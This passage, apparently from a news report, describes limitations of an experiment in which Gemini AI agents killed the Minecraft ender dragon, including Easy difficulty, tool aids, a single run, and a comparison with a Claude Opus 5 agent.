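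The run is a limited test of playing Minecraft. Mineflayer plans routes around obstacles and reveals ore behind solid rock, and the agents could read the dragon's internal state. On Easy difficulty, monsters do less damage and players can't starve to death. We also can't tell from a single run how often the team would succeed. Faldor and colleagues mention two other projects that recently beat the dragon, one with a single Claude Opus 5 agent on Normal difficulty. That agent had 37 ready-made Minecraft tools, while the Gemini agents wrote their own.

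The researchers chose killing the dragon as the goal. The agents wrote around a hundred programs an hour before they killed it, but ran only 56 in the day or so they stayed in the world afterward.
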